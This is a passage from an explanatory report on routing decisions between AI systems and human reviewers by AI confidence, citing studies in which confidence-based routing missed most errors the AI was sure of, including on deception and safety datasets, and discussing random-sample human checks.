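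Even there, people never saw most of the AI's errors. The figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences it was unsure of, and the other 125 were among those it was confident about. Giving the fact-checkers more help could not have corrected any of those 125.

In Xu and colleagues' main test, the AI's confidence was a much poorer guide. People were right and the AI wrong on 85 of 952 questions, but the best routing rule sent only nine of those 85 to people. The AI's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%, well above the cut-off. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing correctly between the AI and people every time would have raised it to 77.8%. Xu and colleagues then tried every possible cut-off on the test questions themselves. This gives the rule an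 unfair advantage, but the best cut-off still reached only 69.5%.

Making the AI's confidence more accurate on average would not necessarily help. If an AI is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its confidence is accurate but doesn't show which fifth of the answers to check. Routing requires confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. One can measure this by picking a right answer and a wrong answer at random and seeing how often the AI is more confident in the right one. In Shi and colleagues' data, this happened 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, it happened about half the time, no better than chance, with all 39 ways of calculating confidence they tried.

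People also had a lot to add on questions about deception, which made up 19% of Xu and colleagues' test questions but a third of the 85 that only people got right. People tended to notice a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. Sending the first kind of case to people and the second to the AI might work, but somebody would have to identify the kind of case before knowing whether it involved deception at all.

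Shi and colleagues tested routing more widely, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, AI and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the person or only the AI, whichever was more accurate. Routing did help in some cases, such as factual questions, where sending some items to unassisted people raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. Across all the test items, the best rule for the same pairing raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, far below the ceiling of 79.1%.

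Some of the rules rarely sent items to people. One sent Gemini's items to a person in only 54 of 3,163 cases, and another never did, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. On unsafe instructions for the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people had judged correctly. When confidence is measured by agreement between repeated answers, these wrong answers get the highest possible score.

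Other signals did not solve the problem. The team had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, using rules drawn from Xu and colleagues' findings. This method did about as well as always using the AI. On the three datasets about safety and deception, it and routing by repeated answers both missed the same 59% of the available human corrections, compared with only 3% to 4% on the other five datasets. Methods that read a smaller model's internal activity did better on some datasets and worse on others.

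Giving people help before routing can make the combined answers less accurate, because the help also changes people's confidence. People with subtask delegation were more confident in their answers, so a rule that compared their confidence with Gemini's chose their answers more often. The combination was half a point less accurate than the combination with unassisted people, though this difference could be due to chance.

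People can catch some of the errors an AI makes when it is sure by checking a random sample of those cases, much as a physician checks a weekly sample in Utah's acne pilot. In the fact-checking study, 280 sentences chosen at random from those the AI was sure about would have contained about 21 errors, compared with 111 in the 280 it doubted. Because checking such a sample corrects relatively few errors, it is mainly useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong when it sounds sure.
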